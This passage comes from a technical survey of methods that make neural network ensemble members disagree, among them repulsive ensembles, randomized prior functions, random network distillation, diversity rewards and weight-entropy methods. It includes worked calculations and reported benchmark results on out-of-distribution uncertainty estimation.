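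Suppose two members have a single weight each, at 0 and 1, and the bandwidth h is 1. Their similarity is $e^{-1}$ = 0.368, so the kernel gradient is 2 × 0.368 = 0.736. Dividing by the total similarity of 1.368 gives a push of 0.538, which moves the first weight down and the second one up. If the weights were 3 apart, the kernel gradient would be about 0.0007, and the members would train almost independently. Raising h to 9 would increase the push at that distance to 0.18, so the bandwidth determines whether members that far apart repel each other noticeably.

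D'Angelo and Fortuin got better results when the bandwidth adapted to the current distances between members than when they tuned a constant value. The usual rule for adapting it is the median heuristic. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which two members at the median distance always have a similarity of 1/M, where M is the number of members. For the two weights above, this gives a push of 0.46 at distance 1 and 0.15 at distance 3. The push is now inversely proportional to the distance, so it still acts on members that are far apart.

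The repulsion also becomes relatively weaker as the training set grows, because the log posterior sums over all N training examples while the repulsion does not grow with N. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which applies the method to particle physics, writes the repulsion as an extra term in the average loss per example, with a factor of 1/N. With 50,000 examples, its weight is 1/50,000. This is reasonable for a Bayesian method, since more data should reduce disagreement among members, but it also makes the repulsion weak compared with the loss wherever the data strongly constrain the predictions.

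### When the ensemble matches the Bayesian posterior

The normalised sum of kernel gradients comes from a derivation. Imagine infinitely many members spread over weight space with density ρ, and let π be the posterior. The aim is to turn ρ into π by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. D'Angelo and Fortuin use a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent for probability distributions when moving probability over a longer distance costs more. It moves a member at w with velocity

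$$\nabla \log \pi(w) - \nabla \log \rho(w)$$

The first term moves members towards more probable weights, and the second moves them away from crowded regions. The two terms cancel everywhere only when ρ equals π.

The density ρ is unknown in practice, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it by placing a copy of the kernel on each member and summing the copies. The gradient of the logarithm of that sum is the repulsion term. They conclude that the ensemble converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity. This convergence requires a consistent estimate of the density gradient, meaning one whose error vanishes as members are added. For the kernel estimate to be consistent, the bandwidth must also shrink to zero.

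How far a small ensemble falls short can be calculated for a single weight. Let the posterior be a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Two members without repulsion both end at 0. With repulsion and h = 1, they settle at −a and a, where the pull towards the centre equals the push:

$$a = \frac{4a\,k}{1+k}, \qquad k = e^{-4a^2}$$

The solution is k = 1/3 and a = 0.52. The variance of the two members is a² = 0.27, about a quarter of the posterior variance. No other fixed bandwidth raises this variance above 0.28. If h is 2 or more, the pull is stronger than the push at every distance, and both members end at 0. The push from this kernel fades to zero as two members meet, so it does not guarantee that their weights will differ, although D'Angelo and Fortuin write that repelled members can never have the same weights.

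Adding members without shrinking the bandwidth doesn't fully solve the problem. With infinitely many members and h = 1, the members' variance in this example is 0.5, because the smoothed density matches the posterior and the smoothing accounts for the other half of the posterior's variance. D'Angelo and Fortuin saw a related weakness when they fitted 100 members to a two-dimensional bell curve. Two more elaborate estimators of the density gradient fitted the curve almost perfectly, but D'Angelo and Fortuin do not list the simple kernel estimate among the methods that did.

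Real networks have millions of weights and many separate basins. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* that ensembles typically have only five to ten members, so most of the posterior's peaks remain unexplored. They also cite studies in which random starting weights were enough to keep so few members out of the same local optimum. Repulsion is therefore useful at this size mainly if it leads members to optima whose functions differ, and the convergence theorem does not address whether it does.

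Practitioners also often depart from the derivation. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, the derivation requires a repulsion strength of exactly 1, but people can tune this factor to regulate training and the degree of diversity. An ensemble with a tuned strength no longer has the posterior as its limit. D'Angelo and Henning showed that even the exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs well only under a suitable prior.

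### Stein variational gradient descent

The idea of repulsion came from an earlier method, Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang introduced in 2016. Its update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{\epsilon}{M}\sum_{j}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla \log p(w_j \mid D) + \nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

The second term is again a repulsion, but in the first term each member now follows an average of all members' training gradients, weighted by similarity. For the two weights at 0 and 1 with h = 1, the first member moves by 0.5 times its own gradient plus 0.184 times the other member's gradient, and the repulsion adds a push of 0.368.

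D'Angelo and Fortuin consider this averaging dangerous for neural networks. Two members in different basins may need very different weight changes, and the distance between weight vectors with millions of entries is a poor guide to whether one member's gradient is relevant to another. When all M members are far apart, the Stein update also gives each one only 1/M of its own gradient, so they train more slowly unless the step size is increased. D'Angelo and Fortuin's update leaves each member's training gradient unchanged, so it is closer to a deep ensemble.

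The averaging is a defect only in some settings. In the example with one weight and a bell-curve posterior, two Stein members with h = 1 reach a variance of 0.40 instead of 0.27, and a larger bandwidth brings the variance closer to the correct value of 1. The argument against the Stein method applies to high dimensions and multiple basins.

### From weights to outputs

Weight repulsion assumes that networks whose weights are far apart will give different outputs, as *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) states explicitly. This is often false. Reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weight vector but not the function, and 64 units have about $10^{89}$ orderings. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged.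 Repulsion can therefore drive two members far apart in weight space while they still make the same predictions.

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained ensembles of final layers on the features of one frozen image classifier. The final layers became almost identical, with a weight diversity of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty that pushed their weight vectors towards right angles raised the diversity to 0.98, but the variance of their predictions on familiar images was still only 0.00005, compared with 0.0221 for a deep ensemble.

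D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also defined the repulsion in function space. Let $f_i$ be the list of outputs that member i gives on a batch of training inputs. The update becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\, J_i^\top\left(\nabla_{f_i} \log p(f_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{f_i} k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the desired change in each output. The Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and multiplying by its transpose converts the desired output changes into weight changes. Reordering hidden units no longer makes two members count as different, because networks that compute the same function have a kernel value of 1 whatever their weights. The posterior is now over functions, so the update also needs the gradient of a prior over functions. D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate this gradient numerically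 from the prior over weights.

In principle, the kernel should compare two functions at every possible input, but in practice it compares them only on the training batch. Repulsion therefore affects disagreement elsewhere only indirectly, and it can fail badly, as it does in the linear model with two weights. The model's only training input is (1, 0), where the output depends only on the first weight and the Jacobian is (1, 0). Repulsion can push the members' first weights apart but never changes their second weights. If it leaves two members 0.2 apart at the training input, they differ by 2 at (10, 0), but their difference at (0, 3) is the same as without repulsion. Repulsion has made both members less accurate at the training input without adding any disagreement along the second axis, which the data do not constrain.

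In a very wide network, the same calculation uses the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$. Suppose the repulsion pushes the outputs at the training inputs $X$ by a small step $v$, and the Jacobian converts this push into a parameter update. The output at $x$ then changes by an amount proportional to $\Theta(x,X)\,v$. If training on $X$ has little effect on the output at $x$, so does the repulsion. Repulsion can work better in ordinary networks than this suggests. For instance, D'Angelo and Fortuin found that output repulsion increased the uncertainty between two clusters of training points in a regression problem.

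Output repulsion also works against fitting the training data. In *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022) note that most training images have one clearly correct label, so members' outputs can differ little without being wrong. They suggest this may be why output repulsion underfits on image datasets.

Even so, scientists use both forms of repulsive ensemble. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) moves the repulsion to function space because large networks with distant weights may encode the same function. Since its networks predict a variance as well as a mean, it compares members by the log-likelihood they assign to the data. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a repulsive ensemble to separate real astronomical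 detections from false ones. After training, a repulsive ensemble makes predictions in the same way as an ordinary one, with no extra computation.

### Members that respond to different features

If members must agree on the training labels, they can still differ in how they arrive at them. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, look at the input gradient, which shows how a model's output responds to small changes in each input feature. They call two models f and g locally independent at x if a small step in the direction that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. For a step of size ε along the gradient of g,

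$$f\big(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)\big) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

so independence requires perpendicular gradients. Their method adds the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients to the loss, averaged over the training inputs.

Suppose a dataset has two features that are always equal, and the target equals both. A model that uses only the first feature and a model that uses only the second both fit the data perfectly, and their input gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. At the unfamiliar input (3, −3), they predict 3 and −3. Two ordinary linear members whose weights start near zero would both learn the average of the features and predict about 0. Here gradient repulsion creates disagreement away from the data without worsening the fit, which output repulsion on the same training inputs could not do.

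Inputs with d features allow at most d mutually perpendicular gradients, which limits the number of such models. If the data lie on a thin manifold, the gradients can also be perpendicular because of directions that lead off the manifold, while the members behave identically on every realistic input. Ross and colleagues treat this as spurious diversity and suggest projecting the gradients onto the manifold before comparing them. Whether it is spurious depends on what the ensemble is for. The two models in the example differ only off the line where the features are equal. This difference doesn't improve accuracy on the line, but detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on it.

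Trinh and colleagues use input gradients in the repulsive update itself. They compare only the gradient of the correct class's output and rescale each gradient to length 1, because gradients shrink towards zero as a classifier becomes certain of its training labels. Two networks whose gradients point in different directions at some input must compute different functions, so the method avoids the redundancy of weights, where different weights can give the same function. The gradients at that input do not determine how much the networks differ far from it. One version of the method repels members more strongly along the directions in which the training images vary most, to make them rely more on those directions and less on faint patterns that image corruption easily destroys.

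Yashima and colleagues instead make the members' hidden features, the values that enter the final layer, repel one another. Their example is a photograph of a male lion, which a network can recognise by either the mane or the face. Each member has its own feature extractor, but all members share one final layer so that their features can be compared. Without a shared layer, feature 17 in one member would have nothing to do with feature 17 in another. The repulsion acts only in the few directions of feature space that affect the loss most, because differences in other directions would not change any prediction.

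*DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021) reduces the information that members' features share. Features that identify the same class must have something in common, so the method targets the mutual information between two members' features given the class. If two members both encode the grass behind a particular horse, their features share information beyond the label "horse", and both may fail on the same images.

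An additional network, the discriminator, estimates this quantity from pairs of features. In some pairs, both members' features come from the same image, and in others they come from two images of the same class. If the discriminator can distinguish the two cases, the members share details specific to the image. The members are trained to prevent this while still classifying correctly.

The methods compare as follows:

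| Method | What it pushes apart | Where it compares members | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo and Fortuin, weight version | Weights | No inputs needed | Members train together, with one kernel value per pair |
| D'Angelo and Fortuin, function version | Outputs | Training batches | As above, plus a prior over functions |
| Ross and colleagues | Directions of input gradients | Training inputs, labels not needed | About 1.5 times the training time |
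| Trinh and colleagues | Directions of the correct class's input gradients | Training inputs with labels | 101 seconds per pass through the data instead of 31 |
| Yashima and colleagues | Hidden features | Training inputs | 17 seconds per pass instead of 16 |
| Rame and Cord | Information shared beyond the class | Training inputs with labels | A discriminator and one loss term per pair: 10 for five members, 45 for ten |

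Gradient repulsion takes a lot of computation because training must differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights. Feature repulsion uses values that the network already computes.

### Repulsion on a shared network

More recent methods reduce computation by having all members share the same network except for its last part. Steger and colleagues train several final layers, or heads, on one pretrained network and repel their outputs from one another. With 512 features, ten classes and ten heads, this requires 51,300 trainable weights. Repelling the heads' weights instead of their outputs gave no improvement over training the heads without repulsion.

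They also switched to comparing members on images from other datasets or training images with shuffled patches, instead of on the training data, where disagreement conflicts with the labels. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which covers the same method, calls the choice of these inputs critical. But the heads still share their features, so repulsion cannot help when the pretrained network represents an unfamiliar image the same way as a familiar one.

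Gillis and colleagues keep the training inputs but compare hidden values inside the heads. Each head computes a short list of numbers from the shared features and then its class scores. A penalty pushes the covariance matrix of all these numbers, across all heads, towards the identity matrix. If a number in one head always rises and falls with a number in another, their entry in the matrix is far from zero and the penalty is high. Training with this penalty raised the variance of predictions on familiar images from 0.00005 to 0.0093, about 42% of the deep ensemble's value, and the method needs only one pass through the large network. The increase shows that the heads no longer compute the same function, but it is not useful in itself, because a detector needs the variance to be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

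Another way to save computation is to avoid comparing every pair. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) trains one reference network g on the original data and then penalizes each member $f_i$ for staying close to it:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{average of } e^{-\|f_i(x)-g(x)\|^2/2\delta^2}$$

The average is over training inputs with added noise, which lie near the edge of the data. δ sets how large a difference is enough. With ten members, comparing each one with the reference takes ten comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 45. But this penalty does not push the members away from one another. If the reference predicts 0 at some input and every member predicts 5, the penalty is close to zero even though the members agree completely.

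## Controlling predictions off the data with priors, chosen inputs and weight spread

Most repulsive methods compare members on or near the training inputs, so they change predictions elsewhere only indirectly. Other methods change those predictions more directly by adding a random function to each member, rewarding disagreement at inputs chosen for the purpose, or enlarging the weights that barely affect predictions on the training data.

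### A fixed random function in every member

An agent learning a video game may act for thousands of steps before it earns any reward. Until then every outcome it has seen is zero, and an ensemble trained on those outcomes may predict zero everywhere. Resampling the data for each member doesn't help, because every resample contains only zeros. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving each member a second network that never trains. Each member k goes through these steps:

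1. Draw a network $p_k$ with random weights and keep it fixed. This is the prior function.
2. Perturb the training data, either by adding noise to the outputs or by resampling the examples.
3. Train another network $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the perturbed data.
4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

Near the data, $f_k$ learns to cancel the errors in the prior function $p_k$. Nothing corrects $p_k$ far from the data, so differences between the members' prior functions make their predictions differ there.

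For linear models with Gaussian noise, the paper proves that each member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior if training penalizes the squared weights of $f_k$ with strength equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Suppose a model has one weight with prior variance 1, and the data contain nine direct measurements of it, each with noise variance 1. A trained member then equals a tenth of its prior draw plus a tenth of the sum of the nine perturbed measurements. The prior draw contributes 0.01 to the variance between members, and the perturbations contribute 0.09. The total of 0.10 is the correct posterior variance, 1/(9 + 1). Without the perturbations in step 2, the variance would be only 0.01, which is far too low.

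The main experiment uses an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, falls one row per step and chooses whether to move left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right every time collects the reward of 1. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn to do so. Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 small networks on grids up to N = 60. Only the ensembles with prior functions solved the large grids, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. For N = 60, N³ is 216,000 and $2^N$ is about $10^{18}$.

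Pulling each member's weights towards its own random starting values would also give exact posterior samples in the linear case, but it had little or no benefit in the grid experiment. Osband and colleagues suspect that a penalty on the weights of a large network does little to control its outputs. They also found that algorithms that reward visits to rarely seen states scaled much worse than prior functions, even with exact visit counts. On a harder task, swinging up a pole from a hanging position, only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward.

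These results show that the disagreement is useful for exploration, but exploration can work even when the size of the disagreement is inaccurate. If a member overestimates the value of a state, the agent visits that state and the new data correct the error. Someone who only relies on the ensemble's error bars doesn't collect new data that would correct them.

### A random function that completes the Bayesian posterior

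A standard wide ensemble falls short of a Bayesian posterior because its starting covariance K contains only the last layer's part of the neural tangent kernel Θ. He and colleagues supply the missing part with an added function:

$$\delta(x) = \nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a second, independent draw of the starting weights, with the last layer's entries set to zero. In a very wide network, δ has covariance Θ − K, so f + δ starts with covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. δ stays fixed during training, so it leaves the gradients unchanged and training still follows Θ. Because the starting covariance and the training kernel are now both Θ, the ensemble's variance becomes the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ and noise-free data. The average prediction is the same as for a standard ensemble.

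The paper also proves that the new variance is never smaller than that of a standard ensemble. The added function is independent of the starting function, so whatever remains of it after training can only add variance. In the earlier example with one training input, a standard ensemble had a variance of 0.68 at the query, where q was 0.8. If δ has variance 2 at both inputs and correlation 0.9 between them, it adds nothing at the training input and 2(1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8²) = 0.40 at the query, for a total of 1.08 there.

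More variance is not always better. He and colleagues say there is no general rule for when the extra caution helps, because real models never match the assumptions exactly. They trained ensembles to predict delays on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and tested them on later flights. The modified ensembles had slightly worse likelihoods than standard ones when the test flights came soon after the training flights, and better ones as the gap grew.

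For classification, they treated the class labels as numbers to regress on. They trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and typeface letters, counting every answer on a letter as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had over 15% lower error than all the baselines, but they made about 0.2% more errors on digits alone. The same comparison showed no clear difference for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. The scale of the regression targets relative to the added function was an important setting, because changing it could improve accuracy on familiar data but make predictions on unfamiliar data less cautious, or the reverse.

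### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation, which Burda and co-workers introduced for exploration in reinforcement learning, also uses a fixed random network but needs no ensemble. It trains a predictor network u to copy the outputs of a fixed random network g on the training inputs, without using the training labels. The uncertainty score at a new input is the squared difference between the outputs of u and g.

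This method is closely related to randomised priors, because training u to match g is the same as training the sum u + (−g) to output zero. The error u − g is therefore one member of a randomised-prior ensemble whose training outputs are all zero and unperturbed. In the infinite-width formula, disagreement doesn't depend on the training outputs, so setting them all to zero doesn't change it.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the exact relation in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. If u and g have the same architecture, their difference starts with covariance 2K instead of K, so its expected squared value after training is twice the variance of a standard deep ensemble. The paper's first corollary omits the factor of two, but its proof and a later theorem include it. Practitioners usually give both networks several outputs and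 average the squared errors. With H outputs, half this average has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of H + 1 separately trained networks.

That distribution also implies that a small ensemble's disagreement is a noisy estimate of the true variance, with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/H}$. For a standard ensemble of five, H is 4 and the typical error is about 71%. Reducing the error to 6% takes about 500 outputs, which random network distillation can produce with little compute because they share one network body.

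The Bayesian version replaces g with the function δ of He and colleagues, which is built from the predictor's gradients at initialization. Each output's error then equals a random draw from the posterior minus the posterior mean. Adding this error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample, and different outputs give independent samples.

The equivalences hold for infinitely wide networks with squared-error loss, a fixed dataset, and gradient descent on the whole dataset in infinitesimally small steps. Zanger and colleagues checked them with small networks on ten training points in three dimensions, and the difference between the scores shrank as the networks got wider. One part of the equivalence has to fail at finite width, because the variance from random differences between the members' kernels depends on the training labels, and a method that doesn't use the labels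 cannot reproduce it. A fixed dataset also describes reinforcement learning poorly, since the agent's choices keep changing the data.

Zanger and colleagues list two methods from 2026 that rest on the same theory. One estimates an ensemble's uncertainty with a single model, and the other adapts the idea to uncertainty in predicted long-term rewards.

### Rewarding disagreement at chosen inputs

A more direct way to get disagreement away from the data is to include it in the training objective. The method of Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, trains all members together. In its basic form, it minimises

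$$\text{average training loss} \;-\; \gamma \cdot \text{average over } x \sim Q \text{ of } \mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(x)\big]$$

The distribution Q covers the input space broadly, for example uniformly, and γ sets the strength of the reward. The training loss keeps the members' predictions similar at the data, while the reward pushes them apart wherever the samples from Q fall. Unlike repulsion on training batches, the reward doesn't require the members to disagree about the labels.

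Jain and colleagues tested the method on 38 datasets of proteins binding to DNA, nine standard regression datasets and a collection of face photographs. They report significantly better predictions and calibration on OOD examples, with no loss on familiar ones. The uncertainty estimates also improved Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm chooses the next experiment by looking for inputs that are promising or uncertain.

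The objective doesn't determine how much the members should disagree. In the linear model with two weights, the members' second weights could move apart indefinitely without raising the training loss, and the reward would keep growing. The final variance would depend on γ and on when training stopped, so it wouldn't measure how much the ensemble doesn't know.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on Q. With one or two input features, a few hundred uniform samples cover the whole range. With images, almost every uniform sample is static, so the reward affects predictions on realistic pictures only if the network generalises from static to them. Training a single classifier to have low confidence on noise had the same weakness, since it left confidence on photographs of other classes unchanged. In their work on weight entropy, de Mathelin and colleagues identify poor generalisation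 to other OOD inputs as the drawback of all methods of this type.

Their tests partly support the criticism. They split each of eight regression datasets into an inner half and an outer half along the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the extrapolation test they trained on the inner half and treated the outer half as OOD, and in the interpolation test they did the reverse. The method of Jain and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.756 for extrapolation and 0.645 for interpolation, compared with 0.759 and 0.676 for an ordinary deep ensemble. However, de Mathelin and colleagues chose γ by the likelihood on familiar data, which does not measure disagreement elsewhere and may have favoured small values.

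### Different answers on unlabelled data

Unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used are often easy to collect, and they are more realistic than uniform noise. Two methods from 2022 train ensemble members to give different answers on such examples. Both are mainly meant to improve accuracy when the training data contain a shortcut. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background, so the labels are not enough to determine which it should use.

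Pagliardini and co-workers proposed D-BAT in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains the models one after another. For two classes, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the finished first model and the new second model give to "cow". The second model minimises its usual loss on the labelled data plus a multiple of

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

averaged over the unlabelled inputs. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that labels drawn from the two models differ. If the first model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model also gives 0.9, and 0.20 when it gives 0.1. If the first model relies on the background and the unlabelled photographs show cows on sand, the second model can lower its penalty by using the animal instead.

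DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several heads on one shared network and encourages their predictions to be independent rather than opposite. It penalises the mutual information between two heads' predictions across a batch of unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. (The uncertainty score also called mutual information compares the members' predictions at a single input.) A head that always gives the same prediction would also make this penalty zero, so another term keeps each head's class frequencies near chosen proportions. After training, DivDis uses a small number of labels to choose which head to keep.

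The two penalties can therefore conflict. With two equally common classes, heads that disagree on every input satisfy D-BAT completely but get the highest possible DivDis penalty, log 2, because each head's prediction determines the other's. Independent heads, which minimize the DivDis penalty, would agree on half the inputs.

Both methods need unlabelled data on which the possible rules give different answers. If the unlabelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, D-BAT penalises the second model for correct predictions, and more training cannot separate the animal from the background. When the data are suitable, a test on similar images shows that the members learned to disagree on that kind of image. It gives little evidence about other unfamiliar inputs, so a fair test of the ensemble as a detector needs OOD data unlike the unlabelled examples.

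### Weights as large as the training loss allows

It's possible to increase disagreement without choosing any inputs. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, reverse the usual practice of keeping weights small. Each member trains separately and, at every step, compares its training loss with a threshold τ. If the loss is above τ, the member takes an ordinary step. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers

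$$\text{loss} - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log \theta_k^2$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$ are the weights. The second term makes every weight grow. The derivative of log θ² is 2/θ, so it pushes each weight away from zero on the side where it already is. When the data don't constrain a weight, members that start with opposite signs therefore move apart.

The paper analyses linear models to find out which weights grow. Write $s_k^2$ for the mean square of feature k over the training inputs, $\theta_k^*$ for the weight that fits the data, and $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of that weight across members. Varying the weights raises the expected squared error by $\sum_k s_k^2\sigma_k^2$, so each unit of variance in weight k costs $s_k^2$. The analysis assumes that the ensemble makes $\sum_k \log(\theta_k^{*2} + \sigma_k^2)$ as large as possible within a fixed error budget. The solution is

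$$\sigma_k^2 = \max\left(\frac{c}{s_k^2} - \theta_k^{*2},\; 0\right)$$

where the constant c is such that the total cost equals the budget. Engineers know this as water-filling, because it distributes a limited supply where it goes furthest.

Suppose two features have mean squares of 1 and 0.01, the fitted weights are 1 and 0, and the budget is 0.1. The whole budget goes to the second weight, giving it a variance of 10. The ensemble's variance is then 0 at the input (3, 0) and 90 at (0, 3), although both are equally far from the origin. In the earlier linear example, whose only training input is (1, 0), varying the second weight uses none of the budget, so its variance could grow without limit instead of staying at its starting value.

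The logarithm spreads the variance over several weights. If the objective rewarded the plain sum of the variances, all the variance would go to the one weight where it raises the training loss least. The ensemble would then fail to detect an input that is unusual in any other rarely used feature.

In a deep network, the same reasoning applies to hidden units. A weight can grow large if it follows a unit that the training data barely activate. An unfamiliar input that does activate the unit then produces large outputs that differ across ensemble members. An input that activates only the usual units does not have this effect, even if it looks strange to a person.

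de Mathelin and colleagues tested the method on counting vehicles in pictures from traffic cameras. The ensembles had five small networks each, which used the features of a pretrained image classifier. For τ the researchers took the ordinary ensemble's validation loss plus 25%. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better:

| Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary ensemble | Repulsive ensemble | Anti-regularised ensemble | Familiar pictures: ordinary | Familiar pictures: anti-regularised |
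|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 6.04 | 5.05 | 3.64 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| A bus blocks the view | 3.66 | 3.67 | 2.99 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The improvement on pictures from new cameras was large compared with the decline on familiar pictures. On pictures with raindrops, likelihood did not improve, but the calibration error was the lowest of all the methods.

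Classification was harder. A direct application failed, because a softmax turns large outputs into high confidence. The researchers therefore removed the softmax, trained with squared error and scored each image by how far the outputs were from a clean vote for one class. To see what this change alone achieves, they also trained an ensemble with squared error but no weight growth:

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary ensemble | Squared error only | Anti-regularised |
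|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Digits | 0.627 | 0.930 | 0.974 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | 0.897 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.827 |

The AUROC for digits rises by 35 points, but 30 of them come from the new loss and score. Weight growth adds between 1 and 7 points in each row, which on CIFAR-100 isn't enough to make up for removing the softmax. Accuracy falls from 89.2% to 87.2% on clothing and stays at 91.8% on CIFAR-10. The score also responds to large outputs from a single network, so the gains can't be attributed to disagreement alone.

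### Spreading a distribution of weights

The same group's later method, maximum weight entropy, starts from a trained network with weights $\bar{w}$ and leaves them fixed. It learns how far each weight can vary around its trained value:

$$w_k = \bar{w}_k + \phi_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the method learns the spreads $\phi_k$ by minimising

$$\text{average loss over random weights} - \lambda \sum_k \log \phi_k^2$$

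Up to constants, the sum is the entropy of the weight distribution, which increases as the distribution spreads out. The method draws many sets of weights from this distribution and uses them as an ensemble to make predictions.

de Mathelin and colleagues solve the linear case exactly. If feature k has a mean square of $a_k^2$ over the training inputs, its weight adds $a_k^2\phi_k^2$ to the squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi_k^2$ to zero gives

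$$\phi_k^2 = \frac{\lambda}{a_k^2}$$

Every weight then raises the training error by the same amount, λ. A feature a tenth of the typical size gets a weight with ten times the spread.

This version misses directions in which the data are small when no single feature is small. Suppose two features both have a mean square of 1 and are almost always equal. Each weight gets a variance of λ, so the predictions at (3, −3) have a variance of 18λ. An improved version first rotates the features with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the training data are large or small. If the data have a mean square of only 0.01 along the direction (1, −1), the weights can have a variance of 100λ in that direction. This raises the variance of the predictions at (3, −3) to 1,800λ without changing the average training error. In a deep network, the method does this at every layer.

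The rotation made a large difference in the tests. These are AUROC values for the extrapolation and interpolation tests, averaged over eight datasets, and for recognising pictures from new traffic cameras:

| Method | Extrapolation | Interpolation | New cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.521 |
| Weights pulled towards random values | 0.758 | 0.689 | 0.510 |
| Jain and colleagues | 0.756 | 0.645 | 0.572 |
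| Repulsive ensemble | 0.776 | 0.693 | 0.546 |
| Maximum entropy, five networks | 0.859 | 0.714 | 0.585 |
| With rotation, one network | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.923 |
| With rotation, five networks | 0.927 | 0.873 | 0.969 |

The second row is consistent with Osband and colleagues' finding that random targets for the weights achieve little. With rotation, one trained network and its random variations beat every ordinary ensemble of five on average. The comparison isn't entirely even, because most competitors with a diversity setting used the value that gave the best likelihood on familiar data, while maximum entropy gives up some of that likelihood by design. The researchers also ran each regression test only once.

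The image classification tests used the version without rotation, because rotation so far works only for fully connected layers. An ensemble of five networks ranked first among more than thirty methods at detecting new classes that resemble the training classes, and third at detecting very different images. The ranking excluded methods that train on OOD images.

One recording from the traffic cameras also shows why likelihood can be a misleading test. Around 5:30 pm, raindrops hid many of the cars. The error bars widened with maximum entropy but not with the ordinary ensemble. The human annotator had counted only the visible cars, so the recorded count was too low and nearly matched the ordinary ensemble's confident prediction. The ordinary ensemble would probably have scored better on likelihood, although nobody could tell how many cars were there.

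The wide spread makes predictions on familiar data much worse. In the extrapolation tests, the average negative log-likelihood on familiar inputs (lower is better) was −0.69 for the deep ensemble and −0.04 for five networks with rotation, whose error bars were more than 50 times as wide. Limiting how far the weights may move from their trained values returned it to −0.71. For this reason, de Mathelin and colleagues recommend computing two sets of predictions, one with the full spread to detect unfamiliar inputs and one with the limited spread to use for the rest. An unfamiliar input that goes undetected then receives error bars about as narrow as those of an ordinary ensemble.

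## Tests in regression: gaps and extrapolation

To check error bars away from the data, researchers need inputs where they know the answer but the network has no training examples. Two designs are common in regression. An extrapolation test places the test inputs beyond the outermost training points, and a gap test places them between two clusters of training points. An uncertainty estimate can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an estimate that grows with distance from the centre of the data is high beyond the edges but low in a central gap. Ordinary deep ensembles seem to do worse on gap tests than on extrapolation tests, judging by the results of de Mathelin and colleagues.

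### The cubic toy test

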